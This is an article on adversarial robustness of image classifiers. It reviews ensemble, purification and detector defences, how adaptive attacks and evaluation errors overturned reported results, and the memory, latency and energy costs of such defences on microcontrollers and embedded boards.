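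They combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It shifts each member's scores so that the member's top class scores 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the members is 0. For each class, it then takes the median or third-highest score instead of the average. Suppose two members each give "cat" 0 and "dog" −2, while a third, fooled by the attack, gives "cat" −20 and "dog" 0. The averages are −6.7 for "cat" and −1.3 for "dog", so averaging would let one member change the answer to "dog". The medians are 0 and −2, so the answer remains "cat".

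Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their model reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the model produce changes people can interpret, such as cat-like features when the target is "cat", and took this as a further sign of robustness.

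Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the released code, which gives a somewhat weaker model than the best one in the original paper. Their results at 8/255 are averages over ten runs on 100 test images. Each row from the transfer attack onwards builds on the one before, and the last row takes the better of two attacks:

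| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax uses a middle score, which depends mostly on one member at a time. A tiny change to the image can switch which member that is, so the gradient keeps changing direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples against that easier model, and then tried them on the real system. This lowered accuracy by a further 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Random noise also made the system harder to attack because a single gradient reflects only one random draw, so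 they averaged up to 100 gradients.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had a serious bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found changes of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. By the twentieth round, the changes could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected results.

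Fort also attacked a stronger version of the model within the proper budget and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. A better model or a weaker attack could explain the increase from 13.6%. Less than half of the original 48% may remain.

He also raises a more interesting objection, that some successful attacks may change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. If an attack changes what people see, it seems unfair to count the model's answer as a failure. But two images are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, so most images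 must remain recognisable, and ambiguous ones can explain at most part of the fall to 11%.

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each input. The usual adaptive attack runs PGD on the members' average loss, but this attack can be weak. If two members have opposite gradients, the average gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls, although following either gradient might fool one member and therefore the system half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) presents an attack called ARC, which was much more effective than adaptive PGD on ensembles of two ResNet-20 networks, across all the datasets and norms tested.

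### Larger distortions and weaker attackers

These ensembles still help, since an attacker who must change the image more is easier to notice and may exceed a fixed budget, but the gains are small. The three detectors raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18. The usual budget of 8/255 per colour value permits a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, so this increase would hardly hinder an attacker. The specialists gave a larger gain but required running 21 networks instead of one.

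The other reply is that real attackers often do not have the weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including ADP and the error-correcting codes, against such attackers. They also tested BUZz, which Mahmood and van Dijk helped design. Each BUZz member applies its own secret transformation to the image, and the system flags the image as adversarial unless all members agree.

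Mahmood and colleagues' weaker attacker trains a substitute network on the original images and labels but cannot query the defence. Their adaptive attacker first queries the defence for labels on the training images, so that the substitute learns to imitate the defence. They varied how much of the training data the adaptive attacker had. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies under a PGD variant with momentum, converted from the published differences in accuracy from the undefended network.

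| Defence | Clean accuracy | All data, no queries | 1% of data, with queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One undefended network | 92.8% | 38.4% | 79.3% |
| ADP | 94.3% | 38.5% | 73.1% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.1% | 38.1% | 93.3% |
| BUZz, two members | 85.1% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| BUZz, eight members | 75.7% | 89.2% | 99.3% |

Black-box attackers are weaker when they have little data. Even the undefended network resisted most of the examples made with 1% of the training data. But ADP did no better than a single network, and it was 18.5 percentage points worse when the adaptive attacker had a quarter of the training data. The error-correcting codes helped against the attacker with the least data, but whenever the attacker had more, they did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10.

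With eight members, BUZz did 66.7 points better than the undefended network against an adaptive attacker who had all the training data. An image that BUZz flags counts as a failed attack, so its accuracy under attack can exceed its clean accuracy. Flagging also deprives the attacker of labels for training a substitute model. However, BUZz loses 17 points of clean accuracy, and its protection assumes that the transformations stay secret, although someone who can read a camera's memory could recover them.

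A defence that passes a white-box test may still be vulnerable to black-box attacks. Mahmood and colleagues recommend testing against both, because gradient masking can stop a white-box attack while adversarial examples from a substitute model still succeed.

### What a sound test requires

The attack has to match the way the ensemble makes its decision. If three members vote, an attacker only needs to fool two, so raising the average loss of all three may waste effort on a member whose vote isn't needed. Tramèr and colleagues recommend "consistent" losses, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack, although a simple average was enough to break EMPIR. Where the combining rule has no usable gradient, the tester can attack a smoother version, as Zhang and colleagues did, provided that the final examples are tested on the real system.

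An evaluation should increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling, use several random starts per image, and include at least one attack that searches in a different way. Useful checks include running the adaptive attack without a budget, as described earlier, and comparing it with an attack that ignores the defence. If the adaptive attack does no better than the one that ignores the defence, something is probably wrong with it.

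Zhang and colleagues also used a test with a known answer. They retrained the last layer of the defended model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. Any miss was therefore a failure of the attack. For the multi-resolution ensemble, the original attack found only 60% of these examples, so the ensemble's high accuracy under AutoAttack was weak evidence of robustness.

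Attack code also needs checking, as the accumulating budget error showed. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images to disk, and a separate script measures their distance from the originals and runs them through the unmodified defence. This check takes little effort and would have caught the error before publication.

A single budget can also give a misleading comparison. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend finding the smallest successful perturbation for each image and plotting accuracy against every budget:

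$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images whose smallest known successful perturbation exceeds }\varepsilon$$

Two such curves can cross. In the DVERGE experiments described earlier, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised white-box accuracy at a budget of 0.01 but lowered it at 0.03, so reporting only one of these budgets would mislead readers about the other. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings under AutoAttack also change with the budget. When they moved away from the standard budget, all ten ImageNet models they compared shifted by at least two places under the per-pixel norm, and 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five under the Euclidean norm.

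They also estimate how much a given test might have missed. They run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. The resulting curve is the attack frontier, and the gap between it and a test that uses less computation measures that test's weakness. They then assemble smaller sets of attacks from the pool for a chosen number of passes through the model. With the per-pixel norm, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences that were not used to choose them. With the Euclidean norm, they did so on 12 of 13, using 4,000 passes per image compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack.

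However, the frontier shows only the best result within the pool. If an ensemble's combining rule withstands every attack in the pool, the frontier will be too high and the gap will look misleadingly small. A pool for testing ensembles therefore needs at least one attack written for that rule.

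## Does adding a different kind of defence help?

He et al. (the surname is He) tested two hybrids, feature squeezing and a combination of three detectors, with discouraging results. A fair way to judge an added layer is to measure the whole system's robust accuracy under an attack that targets every part of it, then subtract the robust accuracy of the classifier alone.

### Extra layers in front of an adversarially trained model

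Mixup inference blends each incoming image with other images before classification. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the system makes 15 blends, each with 60% of the input and 40% of a random image from a different predicted class. The classifier scores all 15 blends, and the system averages the scores. Blending shrinks the attacker's change to 60% of its size, but it also reduces the original picture's contrast by the same factor.

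The classifier alone, which already had a form of adversarial training, kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. With mixup inference, the original paper reported 63.4% against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against an adaptive one, so the layer seemed to add more than 14 points. However, the adaptive attack ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the finished perturbations, and averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh blends at each of 50 PGD steps, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The layer then added 1.4 points for 15 times the computation, and they thought that more steps or repetitions would probably reduce accuracy further.

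ME-Net did worse. It deletes a random selection of pixels, estimates the missing values from the remaining ones, and classifies the reconstructed image. The ME-Net paper reported about 50% accuracy at 8/255 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Its attack used the same shortcut as Athalye and colleagues, computing the gradient as if the reconstruction did nothing, but each gradient reflected only one random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 such gradients at every step, accuracy dropped to 32%. With adversarial training alone, the same network keeps over 40%, so adding ME-Net lowered accuracy under attack by at least eight points.

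The likely cause is that ME-Net's random deletions weakened the attack used to generate its training examples. Adversarial training only works if the model learns from strong adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several other defences that add adversarial training to a new mechanism.

They also tested the parts of ME-Net separately, using a version without adversarial training. The reconstruction step did very little, and its output was roughly the image with the pixels still missing. Without the preprocessing, the classifier still kept about 10% accuracy under attack, whereas an ordinary network would normally fall to almost zero. Some of the robustness therefore came from training on damaged images, which adds no computation when the model runs on a device.

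### Dozens of weak defences

Earlier designs relied on having many defences. *ATHENA*, by Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), combines "weak defences", each a classifier trained on images altered in one way, for example by rotation, shifting, compression or noise removal. It averages their outputs or takes a vote. Meng and colleagues trained 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. When the attacker did not know about the defence, at least one of their five MNIST ensembles had a lower error rate than adversarial training under every attack tested.

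The white-box results were much weaker. Meng and colleagues used only the one-step FGSM attack, and the ensemble's error rate was 10% to 20% lower than a single undefended model's. The ensemble gave no improvement at the smallest perturbation size. They point out that adversarial examples took five times as long to make on average, but this is a modest obstacle for an attacker who can prepare the image in advance.

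Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, combined two kinds of protection for MobileNet, a compact ImageNet classifier. One filters or rotates the image, and the other sends it to a set of different networks that check MobileNet's answer and can replace it. Across ten attacks, the full system repaired or flagged an average of 94.1% of adversarial examples, compared with 95.1% for the set of networks without the image transformations, so adding the transformations brought no gain.

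Even the 95.1% is little evidence of robustness, because the attacks targeted only MobileNet. One of the checking networks, an ordinary pre-trained model with no defence, correctly classified between 84% and 93% of the adversarial examples by itself. Most of the apparent protection came from MobileNet's adversarial examples failing to transfer to the checking networks. An attacker who included those networks in the loss would remove that advantage, as the attacks on ensembles in the previous section did.

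### Purifying the image with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure first adds random noise to the incoming image x:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;\eta$$

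Here η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one, and a sets how much of the image is kept. If a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change that the usual budget allows. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation but leave the main shapes, from which the diffusion model can rebuild a clean picture.

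Too much noise also destroys details that the classifier needs. Diffusion time runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. When Nie and colleagues noised CIFAR-10 images up to time 0.1 instead of 0.075, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%. The diffusion model then removed the noise in steps of 0.001, so each image needed about 100 evaluations of the network before the classifier ran. Nie and colleagues call the method unsuitable for real-time tasks. Edge devices need a far smaller model, such as the compressed denoiser in the next section.

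DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained model of the same size that used no extra data. It also worked against several types of attack, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the type used in training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the same architecture, and its last column covers an attack that slightly warps the image instead of changing pixel values independently.

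| Defence | Clean | Per-pixel, 8/255 | Euclidean, 1.0 | Warping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training, per-pixel | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training, warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

If these figures held, DiffPure would be the best argument for hybrids. Nie and colleagues found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robust accuracy further.

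But DiffPure is very hard to test. A white-box attack has to compute a gradient through about 100 network evaluations, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient each time. *DiffAttack*, a 2023 paper on attacking such purifiers, adds that gradients can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The shortcut of treating the filter as if it did nothing doesn't help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut gives a useful gradient for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave most of an image unchanged, but a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to clean images.

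Nie and colleagues tested their purifier more carefully than most, computing full gradients and averaging over 20 random draws. However, robust accuracy was only 39.86% when they used a version with much less randomness, which suggests that the defence relies on randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker access to the random numbers and similarly concluded that these systems mostly avoid effective attack directions through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. The 2026 study of purifiers also found that they rarely restore the original image's response, and more often smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction.

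Later work found the original tests too weak. *ADBM* (2024) calls earlier adaptive evaluations of DiffPure insufficient and uses PGD with full gradients, more steps and many random draws. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the DiffBreak study by Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion steps incorrectly and sampled too little of the randomness. With both problems fixed, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed, even when the system purified an image several times and took a majority vote.

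The number of random draws matters in practice as well as in testing. Suppose an adversarial image fools the purified system on 20% of draws. A test that classifies the image once will record a failed attack 80% of the time. If the system classifies the same image in ten camera frames, with new noise each time, it has an 89% chance of making at least one mistake.

DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which resemble natural image content and are hard for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced both a DiffPure variant and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack aims to keep the image perceptually similar instead of using the usual per-pixel limit, so this result isn't directly comparable with DiffPure's 70.64%. The result still undermines the claim that purification protects against attacks it was not designed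 for.

TARO, a newer diffusion purifier, remained substantially more robust than the DiffPure variant under the same attack. It also resisted adversarial examples made against that variant, although this is an easier test. The evidence comes from TARO's developers, and the history of mixup inference, ME-Net and DiffPure is a good reason to wait for an independent attack before relying on it.

Purification may at least come to need less computation. In the *ADBM* experiments, cutting the number of steps from 100 to one reduced clean accuracy from 90.49% to 17.58% with one method of removing the noise. With another method, clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%.

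### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

A second classifier can recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixed the output probabilities of a standard classifier and a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use the same basic formula:

$$f_i(x)=\log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

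Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the standard and robust classifiers assign to class i, and α is the weight of the robust classifier. The logarithm doesn't change which class scores highest.

Assume the worst case under attack, in which the standard classifier is completely certain of a wrong class j. The mixture still chooses the correct class y if α·h_y is larger than (1 − α) + α·h_j, which rearranges to

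$$h_y-h_j>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The robust classifier must therefore give the correct class a higher probability than any other class, by a sufficient margin. If α is below one half, the required margin is above 1, which is impossible. With α = 0.8, it is 0.25. A robust classifier that gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog" under attack has a margin of 0.4, so the mixture outputs "cat" even if the standard classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1.

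On clean images, the same threshold lets the standard classifier correct some of the robust classifier's mistakes. Suppose the robust classifier wrongly gives "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.35, while the standard classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1. The robust classifier's margin is only 0.05, so the mixture corrects the mistake, with 0.48 for "cat" and 0.32 for "dog". Mixing works well if the robust classifier has large margins when it is right, even under attack, and small margins when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a wide range of robust models.

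MixedNUTS makes the pattern stronger. It rescales the robust classifier's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, giving z, and then computes

$$u=\mathrm{GELU}(z+c),\qquad z'=s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)$$

GELU is a smooth function that pushes low scores towards zero, and the power p stretches large scores more than small ones. If p is 3, for example, values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, so the gap between them grows sevenfold. Values of 1 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.73, so their gap grows less than threefold. The constant s then sets the overall scale. Bai and colleagues choose s, p, c and α without training either network. They attack the robust classifier once on a small set of images, then try 512 combinations of settings, which takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

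On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points over its robust classifier and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. With the same two classifiers, adaptive smoothing gained 9.99 points of clean accuracy but lost 3.95 points of robust accuracy. It also needs an extra network, trained to adjust the mixture. MixedNUTS cut the error rate on clean images by 28.53% on CIFAR-10 and 12.14% on ImageNet, and raised the error rate under attack by 4.70% and 2.62%, respectively.

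These figures are more credible than most because Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to the mixture. MixedNUTS gives the standard classifier's chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, which removes the gradient. Their adapted attack works around this. They also make a modest claim, that the second classifier makes the system more accurate when nobody is attacking but no harder to fool.

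The mixture needed as little as 24.79% more arithmetic than a leading robust classifier alone, but the increase was small only because that classifier was already large. On a device that can barely run a small robust model, adding a standard one might double the computation. Bai and colleagues also trained a single robust network as large as their mixture, and it did no better than a smaller one. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so it remains unclear whether the extra computation would be better used on a single model.

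### Detectors and false alarms

Using several detectors and rejecting an image if any of them objects seems safer than relying on one, but their false alarms add up. If three detectors each flag 5% of ordinary images, independently of one another, the share of ordinary images that at least one of them flags is

$$1-(1-0.05)^3=14.3\%$$

If the three detectors tend to flag the same ordinary images, the total share flagged is closer to 5%. But they may then also miss the same attacks, which would remove the reason for using three.

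False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. A camera network might process 100,000 images a day, ten of them adversarial. If each detector catches 60% of attacks, again independently, one detector catches six of the ten on average and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Three detectors catch 9.4 on average and raise about 14,260 false alarms. The two extra detectors therefore catch 3.4 more attacks a day but add more than 9,000 false alarms, and with all three running, only about one alarm in 1,500 is real.

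Stricter alarm criteria reduce the problem. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each of the three detectors may flag only 1.7% of ordinary images, and each will then miss more attacks. This trade-off was steep in the image-transformation part of the 2019 cross-layer defence, which works like feature squeezing but with three transformed copies of each image. With a low threshold for how far the outputs may differ, it flagged 96.6% of adversarial examples, but also 59% of ordinary images. Raising the threshold reduced these figures to 84.3% and 10%.

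A device also needs a way to respond to an alarm. A door lock can ask for a code, but a drone in flight cannot stop and wait for a person to check the image. Wei and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, so their full system tries to correct the answer before flagging the image.

In the examples so far, the attackers do not try to evade the detectors. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that looked strong even against attackers who do. An ordinary classifier chose a class, and a separate adversarially trained detector for that class then accepted or rejected the image. The original adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the score of any detector for a wrong class, which wasted effort because only the chosen class's detector matters. The new attack picked one wrong class, made the classifier choose it, and then raised the score of that class's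 detector, repeating this for every wrong class. With the detectors set to flag 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

A second version dropped the classifier and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is higher than for most defences in the study but lower than for one ordinary adversarially trained network.

Another defence from the same study rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if a further attack needs too many steps to change it. To pass both tests, an adversarial example must be stable under noise but easy to attack, two properties that seem hard to combine. Tramèr and colleagues started with an adversarial example that the classifier accepted with high confidence and gradually blended it with the original picture. Often at least one of the blends passed both tests.

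If an adaptive attack reduces each detector's success rate from 60% to 10% in the camera example, the three detectors together catch only 2.7 of the ten attacks a day. The number of false alarms stays at about 14,260 because they come from ordinary images.

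## What does a combined defence cost in memory, time and energy?

Most combined defences make a device do more work on every image, even when no one is attacking. The extra work takes time and energy, as well as flash memory, which stores the weights permanently, and working memory (RAM), which holds intermediate results. These costs grow at different rates as a defence gets larger, so a device can run out of one resource while it still has plenty of another.

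### Adding up the parts

Suppose an ensemble has M members that run one after another on a single processor. Member i has sᵢ bytes of weights, needs aᵢ bytes of working memory and takes tᵢ seconds. The costs for one image are then

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i,\qquad T=t_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}t_i,\qquad R\approx b+\max_i a_i,\qquad E\approx P\,T$$

S is the flash memory for the weights, T the total time, R the peak working memory and E the energy. The time t₀ covers work the device does only once per image, such as capturing it. The image is b bytes in size, and the device draws power P while computing.

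An ensemble of M equal members needs M times the stored weights and M times the MACs of a single member. Peak working memory hardly grows if the members run one after another, because each can overwrite the previous one's intermediate results. The device only has to keep a few scores from each member, and the image until the last member has read it. A graphics processor with spare capacity could run the members in parallel and finish sooner, but it would need working memory for all of them at once and would do the same amount of arithmetic.

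The time grows less than M-fold if t₀ is large. *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a platform for building small models, gives times for a network that detects spoken keywords. On an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense board, preparing the sound took 139 ms and running the 8-bit network took 323 ms. Three such networks sharing the preparation would need about 1,107 ms, 2.4 times as long as one. On the ESP-EYE board, preparation took almost as long as the network itself, so three members would only double the total.

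Capturing a camera frame also takes a fixed amount of time, however many networks run. In a demonstration of *MCUNet* (2020), a system for running networks on microcontrollers, capture took about 30 ms per frame and lowered the rate from 10 to 7.3 frames a second. With three networks of the same size, the rate would be about 3 frames a second.

Some defences run one network several times instead of storing several networks. Mixup inference, for example, stores the weights of only one classifier but takes about 15 times as long. A purifier or detector counts as one more part with its own s, a and t, and it determines peak working memory if it needs more than the classifier. EMPIR reduces its overhead by using low-precision members, and a device can lower its average time by skipping members on easy images.

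### How many members fit on a microcontroller?

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Janapa Reddi and colleagues, 2021) defined standard tasks for very small devices. One task, CIFAR-10, uses a small residual network that takes 96 KB at 8 bits per weight. Another, Visual Wake Words, is to decide whether a picture contains a person. Its model, a narrow version of MobileNet, takes 325 KB.

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) ran both networks on the NUCLEO-F401RE, a development board whose microcontroller has 512 KB of flash and 96 KB of RAM, to find out how long an attacker would need to copy them by sending queries. They report that 50,000 queries take 3.4 hours on the CIFAR-10 network and 2.2 hours on the person detector, or about 0.24 and 0.16 seconds per image.

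If the program itself needs 100 KB of flash, the remaining space fits four CIFAR-10 members but only one person detector. The table's energy column is based on an assumed power draw of 50 milliwatts while the chip is computing. This is a round figure, not a measurement, and the energy values scale with it.

| Networks on the board | Flash for weights | Time per image | Images per second | Energy per image |
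|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One CIFAR-10 network | 96 KB | 0.24 s | 4.1 | 12 mJ |
| Two | 192 KB | 0.49 s | 2.0 | 24 mJ |
| Three | 288 KB | 0.73 s | 1.4 | 37 mJ |
| Four | 384 KB | 0.98 s | 1.0 | 49 mJ |
| One person detector | 325 KB | 0.16 s | 6.3 | 8 mJ |

The times cover whole queries, including image delivery, so the figures for several members may be slightly too high. One answer per second could be enough for a doorbell, since visitors usually stay in view for several seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 10 metres between answers.

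The person detector runs faster than the CIFAR-10 network, even though its weights take up more than three times as many bytes. A convolution applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the image size as well as the number of weights. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels has 2,304 weights, but it needs 2.36 million MACs on a 32 × 32 image. A second person detector does not fit in flash, while the CIFAR-10 ensemble becomes slow before it fills the flash.

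Working memory is less of a problem for the ensemble. The largest intermediate results of the CIFAR-10 network take 16 KB each, and a block with a shortcut may hold three of them at once, so its peak is roughly 48 KB. Four members running in turn need little more than that. A single network with twice as many channels in every layer would have about four times the weights and MACs, like the four-member ensemble, but its intermediate results would also double, raising the peak to about 96 KB, which is all the RAM the chip has. The board could store this wider network but not run it in the ordinary way. Small members can therefore use flash that one large network could not, but this comparison does not show which of the two would be more robust.

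The faster NUCLEO-H743ZI2 board has 2 MB of flash, enough for five person detectors. Huckelberry and colleagues found that the board answered queries about as fast as their camera sensor delivered images, at 30 per second. Each detector therefore takes at most about 33 ms, and five would still process about six images a second.

The effect on battery life depends on how often the device runs the ensemble. Suppose a camera classifies one image every ten seconds, and its sensor, radio and sleeping processor together draw an average of 10 mW. On the F401RE figures above, one CIFAR-10 network adds 1.2 mW and four add 4.9 mW. The ensemble quadruples the energy used for classification but raises the camera's total consumption by only a third, so a 10 watt-hour battery lasts about 28 days instead of 37. If the processor already runs continuously, extra members lower the frame rate but barely change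 the power draw.

Purifiers are much harder to fit. Even if DiffPure's diffusion model were as small and fast as the CIFAR-10 classifier, its roughly 100 evaluations per image would take 24 seconds on the F401RE, and real diffusion models are far larger.

### Why robust networks need more capacity

The calculation so far assumes that a network small enough for the device can be a useful ensemble member. Adversarial training makes this harder for a small network, because a robust model has to correctly classify each image and every altered version of it that an attacker can produce.

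Resisting an attacker can take a more complicated model, as an example with two-pixel pictures shows. Each picture is a point whose coordinates are its two pixel values. Two cats are at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.4), and a dog is at (0.5, 0.5), so a straight line at a height of 0.45 separates them. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.12, each point becomes a square of possible pictures. The dog's square contains the point (0.5, 0.4), which is halfway between the two cats. Any straight boundary with both cats on one side has that point on the same side, so no linear model can resist this attacker. The three squares do not overlap, so a boundary that bends around the dog's square would work, but it takes more weights to describe.

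In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested six defences on networks sized for microcontrollers, including CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words models from the MLPerf Tiny suite. They trained each network against PGD at 32-bit precision and then converted it to 8 bits. Clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 78.5% on Visual Wake Words. Both results are below the benchmark's standard-category requirements of 85% and 80%.

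The training made the networks harder to fool. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, had to change images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.42 instead of 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and 2.80 instead of 0.22 on Visual Wake Words. The loss of clean accuracy depends on the task, and was only about one point on a third dataset, of diseased coffee plants. But a doorbell that wrongly decides whether a person is present in more than a fifth of ordinary pictures is unreliable even without an attack.

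Costa and Pinto consider training-based defences easy to move to microcontrollers because a network of the same size runs no slower. But recovering the lost accuracy with a larger network requires more computation for every image. An ensemble whose members are already too small has the same lack of capacity.

Costa and Pinto had more difficulty with PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative network before it is classified. That network grows with the size of the image, and hardware limits led them to evaluate it only on CIFAR-10, whose images have a ninth as many pixels as the 96 × 96 images in Visual Wake Words.

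### The cost of training

Training happens before the device leaves the factory, and its cost follows a different formula. A K-step attack makes each update about K + 1 times as expensive. If C₀ is the cost of training one member in the ordinary way, M adversarially trained members cost about

$$C_{\text{train}}\approx M\,(K+1)\,C_0$$

Training four members against a seven-step attack therefore takes 32 times as much computation as training one ordinary network. Yang and colleagues measured an 11.5-fold increase in training time, which fits this formula for an attack of about ten steps.

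Methods that make the members learn from each other can scale worse. In DVERGE, making the altered images takes about K passes per member, and training on the other members' images takes M − 1 more, so the total is roughly M(K + M − 1)C₀. With ten steps (K = 10), this is 12 times the compute of ordinary training for three members and 17 times for eight. The measured ratio for three members was lower, at 10.5, perhaps because making the images requires only part of the network.

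For a product that sells in large numbers, training still uses less energy than running the model on the devices. Suppose ordinary training of one member takes an hour on a 400-watt graphics processor. The four-member ensemble then needs 32 hours and 12.8 kilowatt-hours. If 10,000 cameras each run the ensemble every ten seconds, the three extra members use about 320 kilowatt-hours a year at the energy per image assumed earlier. It usually makes sense to use more energy in training if that allows a smaller model on the device.

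### A denoiser on an embedded computer

Embedded computers with a graphics processor can hold hybrid defences that are too large for a microcontroller, but the delay can still be large. Kim and Joo (2022) measured this delay on two Nvidia boards of the kind that steer unmanned vehicles in *Time-Constrained Adversarial Defense in IoT Edge Devices through Kernel Tensor Decomposition*. Their defence puts an existing denoiser in front of an ImageNet classifier, Inception-V3. The denoiser is a network that estimates the attacker's perturbation and subtracts it from the image.

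On the Jetson AGX Xavier, the classifier took 86.3 ms per image and the denoiser 160.7 ms, so adding the defence nearly tripled the time per image, to 247 ms. On the older Jetson TX2, the defence raised the time from 103.9 to 350.3 ms.

Kim and Joo reduced the delay with a system called eDenoizer. Its first component is Tucker decomposition, which replaces one large convolution with three smaller ones. The first reduces the number of channels, the second does the spatial filtering on the reduced set, and the third restores the original number of output channels. For a k × k convolution with c_in input and c_out output channels, the MACs at each position change as follows:

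$$k^2c_{\text{in}}c_{\text{out}}\;\longrightarrow\;c_{\text{in}}r_1+k^2r_1r_2+r_2c_{\text{out}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reduced numbers of channels. One layer of the denoiser had 512 input and 256 output channels. With r₁ = 152 and r₂ = 131, its computation fell from 1.70 billion to 0.42 billion MACs, a reduction of 75.4%. Kim and Joo decomposed four large layers, which accounted for about 40% of the denoiser's work, and then retrained the denoiser. The whole denoiser needed 25.41% fewer operations, and its memory use fell from 43 to 35 MB.

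The compression cost little accuracy. The attacks in this table changed each colour value by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Test images | Original denoiser | Compressed denoiser |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 76.53% | 76.38% |
| Attacked, with access to Inception-V3 | 72.37% | 70.59% |
| Attacked using another network, Inception-V4 | 74.86% | 74.45% |

Kim and Joo call the middle row a white-box test, but the attacks used only classifiers, not the denoiser. The accuracy figures therefore show that compression preserves the denoiser's performance on this kind of test, but not whether the hybrid would withstand an attack aimed at it. This limitation does not affect the timings.

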